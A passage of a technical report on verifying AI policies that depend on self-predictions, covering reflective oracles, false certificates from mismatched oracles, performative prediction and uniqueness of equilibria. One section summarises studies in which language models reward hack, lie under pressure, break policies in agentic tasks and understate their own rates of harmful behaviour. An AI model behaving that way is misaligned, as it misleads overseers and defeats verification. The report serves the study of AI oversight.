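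Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game like this one, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. To construct the oracle, we first set its answers to the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2) to match the equilibrium, then use the second part of the existence theorem to fill in the rest. Theorem 4.1 guarantees that the answers we set first are reflective too.

A verifier who knows only that the robots share some reflective oracle can therefore conclude only that they play some Nash equilibrium, and one of the three equilibria has a collision rate of one half. A verifier with access to the oracle can find out which equilibrium they play. The robots also need to share the same oracle. If the first robot's oracle corresponds to "both keep left" and the second's to "both keep right", they collide every time, although each makes the best choice against the opponent that its own oracle describes.

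### Two reflective oracles and a false certificate

The example program M outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if the oracle answers yes to (M, 0.3), and never outputs 1 if the oracle answers no. If the verifier shares the program's oracle, it can check the limit of 0.5 with the single query (M, 0.5). The oracle would be certain to answer yes if the program broke the limit, so a no proves that the specification holds.

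The verifier can also measure the probability itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, describes a way to do this by binary search, without running the program. The verifier queries the oracle at 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each query halves the interval that contains the probability, so ten queries narrow it to a width of about 0.001. If the verifier queries the exact value, the oracle may answer at random, but either answer keeps that value in the interval as an endpoint.

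Now suppose the verifier uses an oracle V and the deployed program uses a different oracle D. Both oracles are reflective, but they select different fixed points for the example program.

| | Verifier's oracle V | Program's oracle D |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to (M, 0.3) | no | yes |
| Answer to (M, 0.5) | no | yes |
| Probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with this oracle | 0 | 0.9 |

The verifier queries V about (M, 0.5), gets a no, and certifies the program. The deployed program queries D about (M, 0.3), gets a yes, and takes the unsafe action nine times in ten. Both oracles answer correctly. In a query to V, "M" means M running with V. V's answer is true of that program, but the deployed program is M running with D.

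Comparing V with D would expose the problem, because they give different answers to (M, 0.3). Further tests of V for reflectivity would not, since V passes all of them. The comparison only has to cover the queries a program makes, because the program's behaviour depends only on the answers to those queries. If V and D give the same answer probabilities on them, V can replace D. The example program makes only one query. For a policy that composes its own queries as it runs, the list could be very long, and it may be easier to connect both systems to the same oracle than to show that two oracles agree.

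### Policies that behave the same under every oracle

A developer could instead remove the dependence on the oracle. If we replace the query in the example program with a fixed "no", the program outputs 0 whichever oracle it runs with, and V and D agree about it.

Lemma 10 of Wyeth and colleagues shows that this approach works for every *estimable* distribution, meaning one whose probabilities an ordinary computer can approximate to any requested accuracy. Each such distribution has a single program that produces it under every reflective oracle. The program computes a close enough approximation and samples from it, without using the oracle.

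All three behaviours of the example program are estimable, so each has an oracle-independent version. But the lemma doesn't make the original program oracle-independent. The developer has to choose one of the three behaviours and write a different program that produces it. A program that uses the oracle can still behave the same under every reflective oracle. The contrary program, for example, outputs 1 with probability 1/2 under all of them. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any non-estimable distribution is available under every reflective oracle.

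At the other extreme, reflectivity may place no limit on behaviour. If a program T never halts, a reflective oracle can treat it as outputting 1 with any probability. A second program can query the oracle about T and output 1 with that same probability. This second program always produces an output, but its probability of outputting 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which reflective oracle it uses. A verifier therefore can't prove anything about that probability from reflectivity alone.

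### Who can be expected to share an oracle

Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point" for players who form beliefs about one another. They use this to solve a long-standing problem in game theory by finding a large class of strategies in which players can learn to predict each other while each plays a best response to its own beliefs. They write that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is critical but hard to justify. Two companies' trading systems, for example, have no reason to settle on the same fixed point merely because each reasons consistently.

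Meulemans and colleagues make a similar criticism of their own framework. They describe the shared oracle as a form of "precomputed consistency", because someone has solved for the fixed point before the agents meet. They leave it to future work to find agents that reach approximately consistent predictions without it. It also would not be enough for two developers to build their oracles to the same description. Meulemans and colleagues note that even with the prior beliefs and the encoding fixed in their version of the oracle, it is unclear whether only one oracle fits.

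Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, because the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. The environment doesn't have to use the oracle, but it must belong to the class of environments the agent considers. They suggest more tentatively that a shared oracle may also be a fair model for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

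A verifier and a policy are more like the single agent than like two companies. The same developer often builds both, has no reason to hide one's predictor from the other, and can connect both to the same predictor. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose already works this way, since it consults a predictor to judge that predictor's own answers. But this argument applies only to the system under test. If the world model also contains another company's negotiating agent, a separate argument is needed about which predictor that agent uses.

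### An agent that predicts its own future actions

Self-AIXI is the most developed theoretical example of an agent that relies on a self-model. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that plans ahead using a weighted mixture of all the environments a computer could simulate. Instead of planning ahead, Self-AIXI uses a belief ξ about its environment and a belief ζ about its own policy. For each available action, it calculates the total reward it expects if the environment responds as ξ predicts and its own later actions follow ζ. Later rewards count for less in this total. Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest total.

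For the agent to learn to predict itself, ζ must not rule out the policy the agent follows. This is hard to arrange because that policy depends on ζ. If we add the policy to ζ's list of policies, ζ changes, and the policy may change too. Catt and colleagues, who introduced Self-AIXI in 2023, assumed that the policy was on the list but did not construct a list for which this is true.

Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of all the policies that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out. By Theorem 30, this class contains a Self-AIXI policy and the belief ζ that it uses, and ζ *dominates* the class. This means that for every policy in the class, ζ gives each possible history at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the policy gives it. The theorem requires that an ordinary computer can estimate ξ, the agent's belief about its environment. As far as anyone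 knows, no program can list exactly the environments that an ordinary computer can estimate, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that considers all of them. Theorem 31 removes this limitation by letting policies and environments share one oracle, which makes it possible to list both classes.

Because ζ gives some weight to the actual policy, standard results on Bayesian prediction imply that the agent's forecasts of its own actions approach the true probabilities as its history grows. This applies only to situations the agent gets into. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example called "sink or swim". An agent on an island wants to reach another island and could easily swim there. Once in the water, it could also choose to sink, and it isn't certain that it would choose to swim. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks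 it would swim with probability 0.4, jumping in is worth only 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in its own later choices acts nearly optimally, but has marked the theorem as broken because of a gap in the proof. For any fixed number of planning steps, including the single step that Self-AIXI uses, Meulemans and colleagues construct an environment and a prior for which the agent never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though those beliefs include the truth. Their proof holds for every oracle, including a useless one that always answers 0.

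A verifier that shares the oracle is in a better position than the agent, because a query can include a history. The verifier can ask what the agent's program would do after jumping into the water, and the oracle predicts that it would swim, since swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0. The verifier should therefore query the oracle about the policy's program rather than rely on ζ, the agent's learned belief about itself. The difference matters most for specifications about rare situations, such as how a system responds to an emergency it has never encountered.

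Unlike Self-AIXI, which updates its beliefs about its policy and its environment separately, Meulemans and colleagues' agents treat themselves and their environment as one universe and hold a joint belief about both. Their own actions can therefore be evidence about what others will do. This affects how two copies of one agent play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect because they judge an action only by what it causes. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can cooperate because they can reason that a copy is likely to make the same choice. A verifier therefore has to know the policy's decision rule as well as its oracle.

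Keeping the beliefs separate may matter less in the long run. Wyeth observes that when all the beliefs come from programs with a reflective oracle, the separate and joint versions assign probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor. With enough evidence, either kind of agent can learn what the other assumed at the start.

A verifier can query a reflective oracle about a particular program, but Meulemans and colleagues' main construction, the reflective universal inductor, only answers queries about its own averaged forecast. That forecast converges to the truth in any universe whose programs use the same inductor, but it can be wrong early on. The reflective oracle is therefore the stronger tool for a certificate that has to hold from the first day of deployment.

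### What "the same oracle" would mean for a built system

No system built so far contains a reflective oracle. The closest practical equivalent is a trained model that both the policy and the verifier query, and we can use the theory to identify what would have to match.

The system and the verifier must use the same version of the predictor, with the same weights. Two training runs with the same code and data can produce models that differ on the one query that matters, as V and D do. If the developer updates the predictor that the policy uses, a certificate based on the previous version applies only to the old system.

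The inputs must also match. An oracle's answer depends only on its query, but a language model's answer also depends on the system prompt, the conversation so far, the documents it has retrieved and the tools it can use. If a verifier asks "would you delete these files?" in an empty conversation, and the policy faces the choice after forty steps of work, the model receives different inputs in the two cases.

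Finally, the verifier and the policy must receive answers drawn from the same distribution, but they need not receive the same answer on a given occasion. Separate calls to a reflective oracle are independent, so the probabilities of its answers define it completely. For a language model, settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random its outputs are, therefore have to match.

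Forcing them to receive the same answer can even make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose a developer stores one answer from the oracle and has the contrary program read it on every run. The program then always outputs 0 if the stored answer is yes, and always outputs 1 if it is no. The prediction of one half was correct only because the program received a fresh random answer on each run. A stored answer works for the example program if the oracle's answer is certain, as with V and D, but not if the oracle answers yes one time in three.

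A verifier also has to interpret random answers correctly. With that last oracle, the example program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. A verifier that asks (M, 0.3) once and gets a no may wrongly conclude that the program never outputs 1. The answer proves only that the probability is at most 0.3, which is still enough to establish the limit of 0.5.

### How well language models predict their own behaviour

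Even if the weights, inputs and sampling settings all match, the predictor must also be correct. A reflective oracle is correct by definition, but a language model's forecast of its own behaviour is just another output, and only experiments can show how accurate it is.

Early results on simple tasks were encouraging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Laine and colleagues found Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 somewhat able to predict their own outputs. But every model they tested did little better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules it would apply. Binder and colleagues then trained models to predict details of their own responses to a given prompt, such as the second character. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a trained model predicted itself more accurately than a second model trained on records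 of the first one's behaviour.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out a weakness in that comparison: the two models may differ in ways unrelated to self-knowledge. The study tested 21 open-source models without extra training. It found that a model's judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matched the probabilities the model itself assigns to sentences no better than they matched a nearly identical model's probabilities.

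*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises another objection, that a model could pass Binder and colleagues' test by internally computing its response and reading the requested property from it. In the tests the paper re-examined, a simple linear classifier that saw only the numerical encoding of the input did as well as the model. Such self-simulation confounds a test of introspection, but it would be useful to a verifier, because running the policy is an excellent way to predict it and fails only when the policy reads the prediction.

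Recent experiments have given conflicting evidence about whether models know anything special about themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which models must answer without first reasoning in writing, so that they can't write out the response before predicting it. In one task, a model predicts the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in a response it has not yet given. In another, the researchers let the model reason through an ethical dilemma ten times to measure how often it picks each of two actions, then ask it to predict, without reasoning, which it would choose.

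The ten models listed scored between 38 and 60 percent on the word task and between 54 and 70 percent on the dilemmas. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). GPT 5.2's forecasts of its reasoned choices also matched them much more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did. This suggests that models have some information about their own later decisions. But even the best model got about four words in ten wrong. A verifier needs accurate predictions, and a model can predict itself better than other models do without being accurate.

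Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested something closer to what a verifier would ask. They used nine evaluations, including reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking policies during agentic tasks. Their twelve test subjects included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. Each evaluation measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, such as how often it gave up a correct answer in each school subject when a user objected. They then asked for predictions of these rates and calculated how well the predictions correlated with the measurements, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

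| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, shown its measured behaviour under other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the exact test questions | 0.28 |
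| Other models about themselves, shown the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| No question asked: the average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models did worse when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, not a model of themselves. Frontier models were no better at describing themselves than smaller ones. Nor was the problem a lack of anything individual to know. On the two agentic policy evaluations, where models differed strongly from one another, self-predictions with the exact questions reached correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22. (In those evaluations, the models saw only the opening state of a long interaction, which makes the forecast harder.)

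The two studies are compatible, because predicting a word or a single choice is different from predicting a rate across many situations. Unlike Naphade and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar also asked the same question about AI agents in general, as a control. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall evidence on privileged self-access as mixed, which seems fair. Still, none of these self-predictions is accurate enough to support a verification certificate. Correlation is also a lenient measure for this purpose, because a model that understated every rate by 0.4 would still have a correlation of 1.

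The errors also lean towards missed violations rather than false alarms. When a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate to be 0.15 lower than a generic agent's. On PropensityBench, one of the nine evaluations, direct self-reports understated the true rate by 0.42 on average.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training. The gains didn't transfer broadly to other behaviours. In this report's terms, the training is a reaction map, because it takes a description of the model and returns a model that behaves somewhat differently. The description is correct only at a fixed point of this map.

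A more direct approach is to let the model call a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a counterfactual situation. It therefore gives the model access to its own API, so the model can present that situation to a copy and see what the copy decides. The copy has the same weights, and the model controls its input. Repeated calls would also show how often each decision occurs.

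This works because the copy can decide without calling a further copy. If the example program estimated its own behaviour this way, each copy would need another copy, and the chain would have to end with a default answer. If the default is "no", the last copy outputs 0, so the copy above it also gets a "no", and so on up to the deployed program, which never outputs 1. If the default is "yes", the program outputs 1 with probability 0.9 at every level. The deployed program and the verifier could then have the same weights, prompt and sampling settings and still disagree because their chains end with different defaults.

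## When there is only one equilibrium

If a reaction map has only one fixed point, as the contrary program's does, any two self-consistent predictors must make the same prediction about the system. The verifier therefore doesn't need access to the predictor that the system uses. It also makes no difference whether a proof covers some fixed point, the actual one, or all of them, provided that the system is at a fixed point.

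Uniqueness alone doesn't guarantee that last condition. When the contrary program reads its predictions with a delay, it can alternate between 0 and 1 forever without reaching its only fixed point.

### Banach's contraction theorem

The standard way to prove uniqueness also shows that repeated updating reaches the fixed point. A reaction map f is a *contraction* if there is a number c below 1 such that, for all predictions p and q,

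|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ c |p − q|.

In other words, changing the prediction always changes the behaviour by less, by at least the factor c. Banach's theorem states that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying f repeatedly leads to it from any starting prediction. For probabilities, the proof takes three steps:

- There is at most one fixed point. If p and q are both fixed points, then |p − q| = |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ c |p − q|. Since c is below 1, this is possible only if p = q.
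- There is at least one. Start anywhere and apply f again and again. Each move is at most c times as long as the one before, so the predictions converge to some p\*. Because f is continuous, f(p\*) = p\*.
- Each round brings the prediction closer. The distance from f(p) to p\* is at most c times the distance from p to p\*, so after n rounds at most cⁿ of the original error remains.

The same proof works for distributions over many actions, with a suitable measure of distance between them.

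For example, suppose a program outputs 1 with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The slope is 0.5, so c = 0.5, and the fixed point is 0.4. If the program starts from a prediction of 0 and then reads its output probability from the previous round, its output probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on. If it starts from 1, they are 0.7, 0.55, 0.475 and so on.

With a limit of 0.5, the specification holds at the fixed point of 0.4, but the program that starts from 1 breaks it in the first two rounds. No starting prediction is more than 0.6 from the fixed point, so by the theorem the error after n rounds is at most 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ. This bound is below 0.1 from the third round on, so the verifier can certify the program for those rounds without knowing its starting prediction.

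### Retraining as a reaction map

Developers rarely have a formula for the reaction map. Instead, they usually deploy a model, collect new data and retrain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process converges. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

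Here the prediction is a whole model with parameters θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that the world produces once that model is in use. Retraining takes θ and returns the model that best fits D(θ). A model that retraining returns unchanged is *performatively stable*. The result depends on three numbers:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the average distance that data points have to move to turn one into the other.
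- The *smoothness* β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when either the model or a data point changes. (The loss measures how badly a model fits the data.)
- The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature of the loss. The larger it is, the more steeply the loss rises on either side of the best model.

If the deployed model changes by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd, which changes the gradient of the average loss by at most βεd. The gradient grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum, so the new best model is at most (εβ/γ)d from the old one. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining is therefore a contraction and converges to a unique stable model.

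When the self-model is a single probability that the developer fits by squared error, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the steepest slope of the reaction map. The condition is then that this slope must be below 1, as in the example above.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line, so γ is 0. The only stable model is θ = 0, but retraining from any other starting point ends up jumping between 1 and −1, however small the sensitivity. Another of their examples has no stable model. It is in effect the contrary program with a fixed output at the threshold.

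They tested the theory on a simulated bank, using records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted. The bank predicted default from ten features with logistic regression. After each deployment, the simulated applicants changed three of these features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. These changes were proportional to ε and didn't affect whether the applicants would default. The bank then retrained its model on the altered data.

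Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. But the theoretical condition for convergence was much stricter than necessary. With γ about 0.054 and β at least 2, the theorem applied only when ε was below about 0.027, and only one of the tested values, 0.01, qualified. Perdomo and colleagues also tried a variant in which the bank takes one gradient step per round. No tested value met the condition for that variant, yet it too converged when ε was small. A system that does not meet the condition may therefore still be stable.

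Neural networks fail the test as stated, because their loss is generally not convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead requires the loss to be strongly convex in the network's predictions. The theorem then guarantees unique predictions, although many settings of the weights may produce them. That is enough for verification, which depends on the self-model's predictions and not on its weights. For classes of networks that are not convex, however, the paper proves only that retraining gets close to a stable classifier.

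A unique equilibrium can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem whose only stable model has the highest loss of all models when each is judged on the data it produces. This happens whenever ε is above γ/(2β). If ε is also below γ/β, retraining reliably converges to this worst model. The verifier has only one equilibrium to check, but it still has to check that the specification holds there.

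### Several predictors that influence one another

An autonomous car's planner forecasts drivers, who in turn form expectations about the car, and other companies' cars may be doing the same. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, extend the retraining result to any number of agents that all retrain on data they jointly influence. They collect the influences in a matrix Γ, whose entry for agents i and j is

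Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / μᵢ.

Here aᵢⱼ limits how much a change in agent j's model can shift the gradient of agent i's loss, and μᵢ is the curvature of agent i's loss. Their ratio limits how far agent i's best model can move when agent j's model changes. The test depends on the *spectral radius* of this matrix, which is the long-run factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each round as it passes through the network. With a single agent, the test reduces to the one from 2020.

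Suppose a car's policy changes by up to 2 units for each unit of change in the drivers' behaviour, and the drivers' behaviour changes by up to 0.4 units for each unit of change in the policy. After one trip around this loop, a disturbance is at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times its original size. The spectral radius is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, which is below 1, so the equilibrium is unique even though the policy can change more than the drivers' behaviour does.

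These numbers come from a two-player game in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (Su and Xu, 2026). The paper proves that the same test works for games where players have private information. An older uniqueness test, based on monotonicity, fails on the two-player game.

Keeping track of who influences whom also makes the test less strict. For example, if 100 agents form a ring and each responds only to its neighbour, with strength 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.5. An earlier condition that combined all the influences into one number would give 5, far above its limit of 1.

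If the spectral radius is below 1, retraining converges to the unique equilibrium from any start, but it may do so slowly. With a radius of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the error to a thousandth of its original size. With a radius of 0.99, the same reduction can take almost 700 rounds. Errors can also grow before they shrink. In the car example, an error of 0.1 in the drivers' behaviour can become an error of 0.2 in the car's policy in the next round. A certificate that has to hold from the first day must allow for this growth.

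The guarantee no longer holds when the spectral radius exceeds 1. For a spectral radius of 1 + δ, where 0 < δ ≤ 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct a system with two possible hidden states. Each state has exactly one equilibrium, but the two equilibria are far apart, and the data are too noisy for the agents to learn quickly which one is correct. Whatever learning method the agents use, their expected excess loss grows linearly for on the order of 1/δ rounds, even if they pool their observations.

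This is a worst case, and some systems above the threshold may be easy to learn. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model just above the threshold can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even for a single predictor.

### A uniqueness condition for dynamic games

The agents in these results respond to the current situation. Agents that plan ahead also respond to what they expect others to do later, which makes uniqueness harder to prove. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (Blevins and Jeong, 2026) studies games in which players can act only at random times, so no two ever move at once. Its main example is a market that two firms can enter and leave.

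For two firms that each get to act λ times a year on average, their general theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium if

r > √(2cλ(U + λΨ)).

Here r is the rate at which the firms discount future profits, U is the gap between the highest and lowest profit rates, and Ψ is the corresponding gap for the costs of entering or leaving. The firms' payoffs also include random shocks, and c, which is 1/4 in the standard model, measures how concentrated these shocks are. The proof first finds a set of values that must contain every equilibrium, then shows that the equations defining an equilibrium are a contraction on that set.

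The condition is hard to meet. If λ, U and Ψ are all 1, the firms have to discount the future at a rate of more than 100 percent a year. To find out how often there is a single equilibrium that the theorem doesn't cover, Blevins and Jeong searched for equilibria at 100 million combinations of parameters, starting from at least 5,000 points for each. They found a single equilibrium in 96.69 percent of cases, and three in almost all the others. The theorem covered only 1.0 percent of the cases with a single equilibrium.

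They also prove a less strict condition for the case where the firms act equally often and a firm that leaves recovers its full entry cost. The equilibrium is then unique if competition is weak enough relative to λ, no matter how patient the firms are.

The high overall rate of uniqueness is only moderately reassuring, because it depends on which parameters the search included. There were several equilibria in 16 percent of the markets that can support one firm but not two, have discount rates of at most 5 percent, and let firms act at least once every ten years on average. Each firm in such a market stays if it expects the other to leave. A numerical search can also miss equilibria, so finding just one doesn't prove that no others exist.

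### Whether a capable policy would meet these conditions

All of these conditions require behaviour to respond weakly to predictions, at least after a disturbance has gone all the way around the loop. A policy that is good at pursuing a goal often responds strongly. If one action becomes slightly better than another, the best policy switches to it completely, so its reaction map jumps.

The two delivery robots from the previous section show the conflict. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Suppose each robot now keeps right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−kΔ)), where Δ is the expected utility of keeping right minus that of keeping left, and k measures how sharply the robot favours the better option. If the other robot keeps right with probability s, then Δ = 2s − 1. The steepest slope of each robot's response is k/2, so the pair meets the contraction condition only if k is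 below 2.

That is a severe restriction. At k = 2, a robot that is certain the other will keep right keeps right itself only 88 percent of the time. For every k below 2, in the only equilibrium both robots choose at random with equal odds and collide half the time. Equilibria with fewer collisions appear only when k is above 2, where the equilibrium is no longer unique.

A developer can make the equilibrium unique by penalising a model for moving away from a fixed reference. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that a penalty of strength λᵢ reduces the entries of Γ to aᵢⱼ/(μᵢ + λᵢ), although it usually also moves the equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such penalties may eliminate the desirable equilibria, much as a low k does for the robots.

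Blevins and Jeong find that multiple equilibria become more common as players give more weight to the future. This is a further problem because many capable AI systems will be built to plan far ahead.

The conditions are more plausible when the surroundings barely react to the policy. A policy can respond strongly to weather forecasts because the weather doesn't respond to the policy. The loop may also be weak enough if drivers adjust only slightly to a new kind of car, as in the example with strengths 2 and 0.4.

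### Checking the condition without knowing the reaction map

A verifier can use these theorems with only an upper limit on the reaction map's slope, and sometimes that limit follows from the structure of the problem. Su and Xu give the example of three identical firms that each decide how much to produce. If the price falls by b for each extra unit, and each firm's marginal cost rises by m for each unit it makes, the spectral radius is 2b/(2b + m). This is below 1 for any positive b and m, so the verifier doesn't have to measure either of them.

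In other cases, the limit has to come from data, which is much harder. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that each entry of their matrix is counterfactual, since it describes how one agent would respond if another deployed something different. An outside event that affects both agents can also make it look as if one influences the other. Perdomo and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiment by programming the applicants' responses themselves. For real drivers, the verifier would need a limit on how they respond to policies nobody has deployed yet. That limit would also have to stay valid as the drivers gain experience, because the theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data.

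Testing can show that a reaction map is too steep somewhere, but it can't rule this out. The example program has fixed points at 0, 0.3 and 0.9. If a tester tries only predictions from 0.4 to 1, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.9 every time, so its reaction map looks flat, with a single equilibrium at 0.9.

The program violates every version of the condition. The predictions 0.29 and 0.31 differ by 0.02, but the resulting behaviour differs by 0.9, which is 45 times as much. Predictions closer to 0.3 give even larger ratios, so the slope has no upper limit. Measuring distance differently wouldn't help, because a contraction has only one fixed point under any measure of distance, and this program has more than one. The contrary program also has a jump, but it has only one fixed point. A map can therefore fail the contraction test and still have a unique equilibrium. The verifier then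 needs another proof of uniqueness and another reason to believe that the system is at the equilibrium.

A developer could make the example program pass by adding random noise to the prediction before the program compares it with 0.3. With fresh noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the jump becomes a ramp with a slope of 0.9. The new reaction map is a contraction whose only fixed point is 0.9, so the verifier can now prove that the program settles there, above the limit of 0.5. With noise between −0.8 and 0.2, the steepest slope is again 0.9, but the only fixed point is 0.

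## What decides which equilibrium a real system reaches

Without added noise, the example program still has three fixed points. The one it reaches depends on something in the deployed system, such as the starting value of a prediction, the way a predictor learns, or a line of code that breaks ties. This feature acts as the system's *selection rule*, even if nobody designed it for that purpose, and a verifier has to treat it as part of the system.

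### Basins of attraction

The online discussion that the example program comes from also describes a simple selection rule for it. The rule starts with an oracle that is not yet reflective and improves it in small steps. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes to (M, 0.3). Each round goes as follows:

- Run the program about a million times with the current oracle and count how often it outputs 1.
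- Work out the correct answer to (M, 0.3) if that frequency were the program's true probability.
- Move q one percent of the way towards that answer.

Suppose q starts at 0.5. The program then outputs 1 in about 45 percent of runs. Since 0.45 is greater than 0.3, the correct answer is yes, and q moves one percent of the way towards 1, to 0.505. This makes output 1 slightly more common, so the next round also moves q towards 1. After n rounds, q is 1 − 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ, so q approaches 1 and the program's probability of outputting 1 approaches 0.9.

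The direction depends on whether 0.9q is above or below 0.3, so it changes at q = 1/3. A fixed point's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting values that lead to it.

| Fixed point (probability of output 1) | Starting values of q that lead to it | Expected log loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | exactly 1/3 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | above 1/3 | 0.33 |

The last column is used in a different selection rule, described below. In practice the program never stays at 0.3, because even a small sampling error pushes q off 1/3. If a developer picks the starting value at random between 0 and 1, the program reaches the unsafe fixed point two times in three.

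Testing the program early would not reveal this, because when q starts at 0.5, the probability of output 1 stays below the limit of 0.5 for the first eleven rounds and crosses it in the twelfth. But a verifier that knows the update rule and that q starts at 0.2 can prove that the program initially outputs 1 with probability 0.18, and that this probability falls every round unless a sampling error makes 0.18 look like more than 0.3. With a million runs, the chance of such an error is negligible.

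For a smooth reaction map, repeated updating moves nearby predictions closer to a fixed point if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and away from it if the slope is steeper. In the startup example, Heitzig gives slopes of about 0.49 at the forecast of 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9, so 0.8 is the boundary between the basins of 0.1 and 0.9. A founder who starts from a neutral estimate of 0.4, and asks again each time her investors have reacted, gets forecasts of 0.31, then 0.23, and eventually 0.1, even though a forecast of 0.9 would also have come true.

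A basin is much harder to map when the model has many parameters. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) studies gradual retraining, where the developer adjusts a model slightly to fit the data that its current version produces. In the paper's simplest example, the model is a single forecast x of a yes-or-no event, and the event's true probability φ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x does. Under squared error, retraining moves x towards φ(x). Both 0 and 1 are stable, and the formula for φ puts the boundary between their basins at about 0.23, so retraining moves a first forecast of 0.2 down to 0 and one of 0.3 up to 1.

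For the general case, Dong and colleagues use a method from control theory to study how retraining changes the *performative risk*, which is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining doesn't minimise this risk directly, because it ignores how the model shifts the data. But if the ignored effect is small enough compared with the slope of the risk, retraining still lowers the risk. The model then can't leave the valley it started in, and it quickly gets close to the valley's lowest point.

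This gives a region that lies inside the true basin. The region may be smaller than the basin, but that error is safe for a verifier because every starting point in the region leads to the equilibrium identified in the proof. The theorem describes a smooth, continuous process, whereas real training takes noisy steps that could carry a model across a nearby boundary. To apply the theorem, the verifier also needs to know how the data change in response to models near the starting point.

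### Predictors that choose the answer with the best score

A predictor might instead work out what each possible answer would cause and choose the one with the best expected score. The table lists the *log loss* at each fixed point of the example program. Log loss, a common training objective, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A predictor that minimises it chooses 0, because an output that never varies is the easiest to predict.

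This rule happens to be safer here than updating from q = 0.5. But suppose the program instead always outputs 1 after a yes and outputs 1 with probability 0.1 after a no. The fixed points are then 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and the log loss is lowest at 1, where the program always takes the unsafe action.

Such a predictor usually doesn't report a fixed point, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The paper studies how these rules work when the forecaster's report influences the outcome. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs. Log loss and squared error are both proper.

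The program from the last section reads a prediction p and outputs 1 with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so its only fixed point is 0.4. The expected squared error of a report p is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is 0.24 at the fixed point and 0.20 at p = 0. Reporting 0 therefore gives the lowest expected error, even though the program then outputs 1 with probability 0.2.

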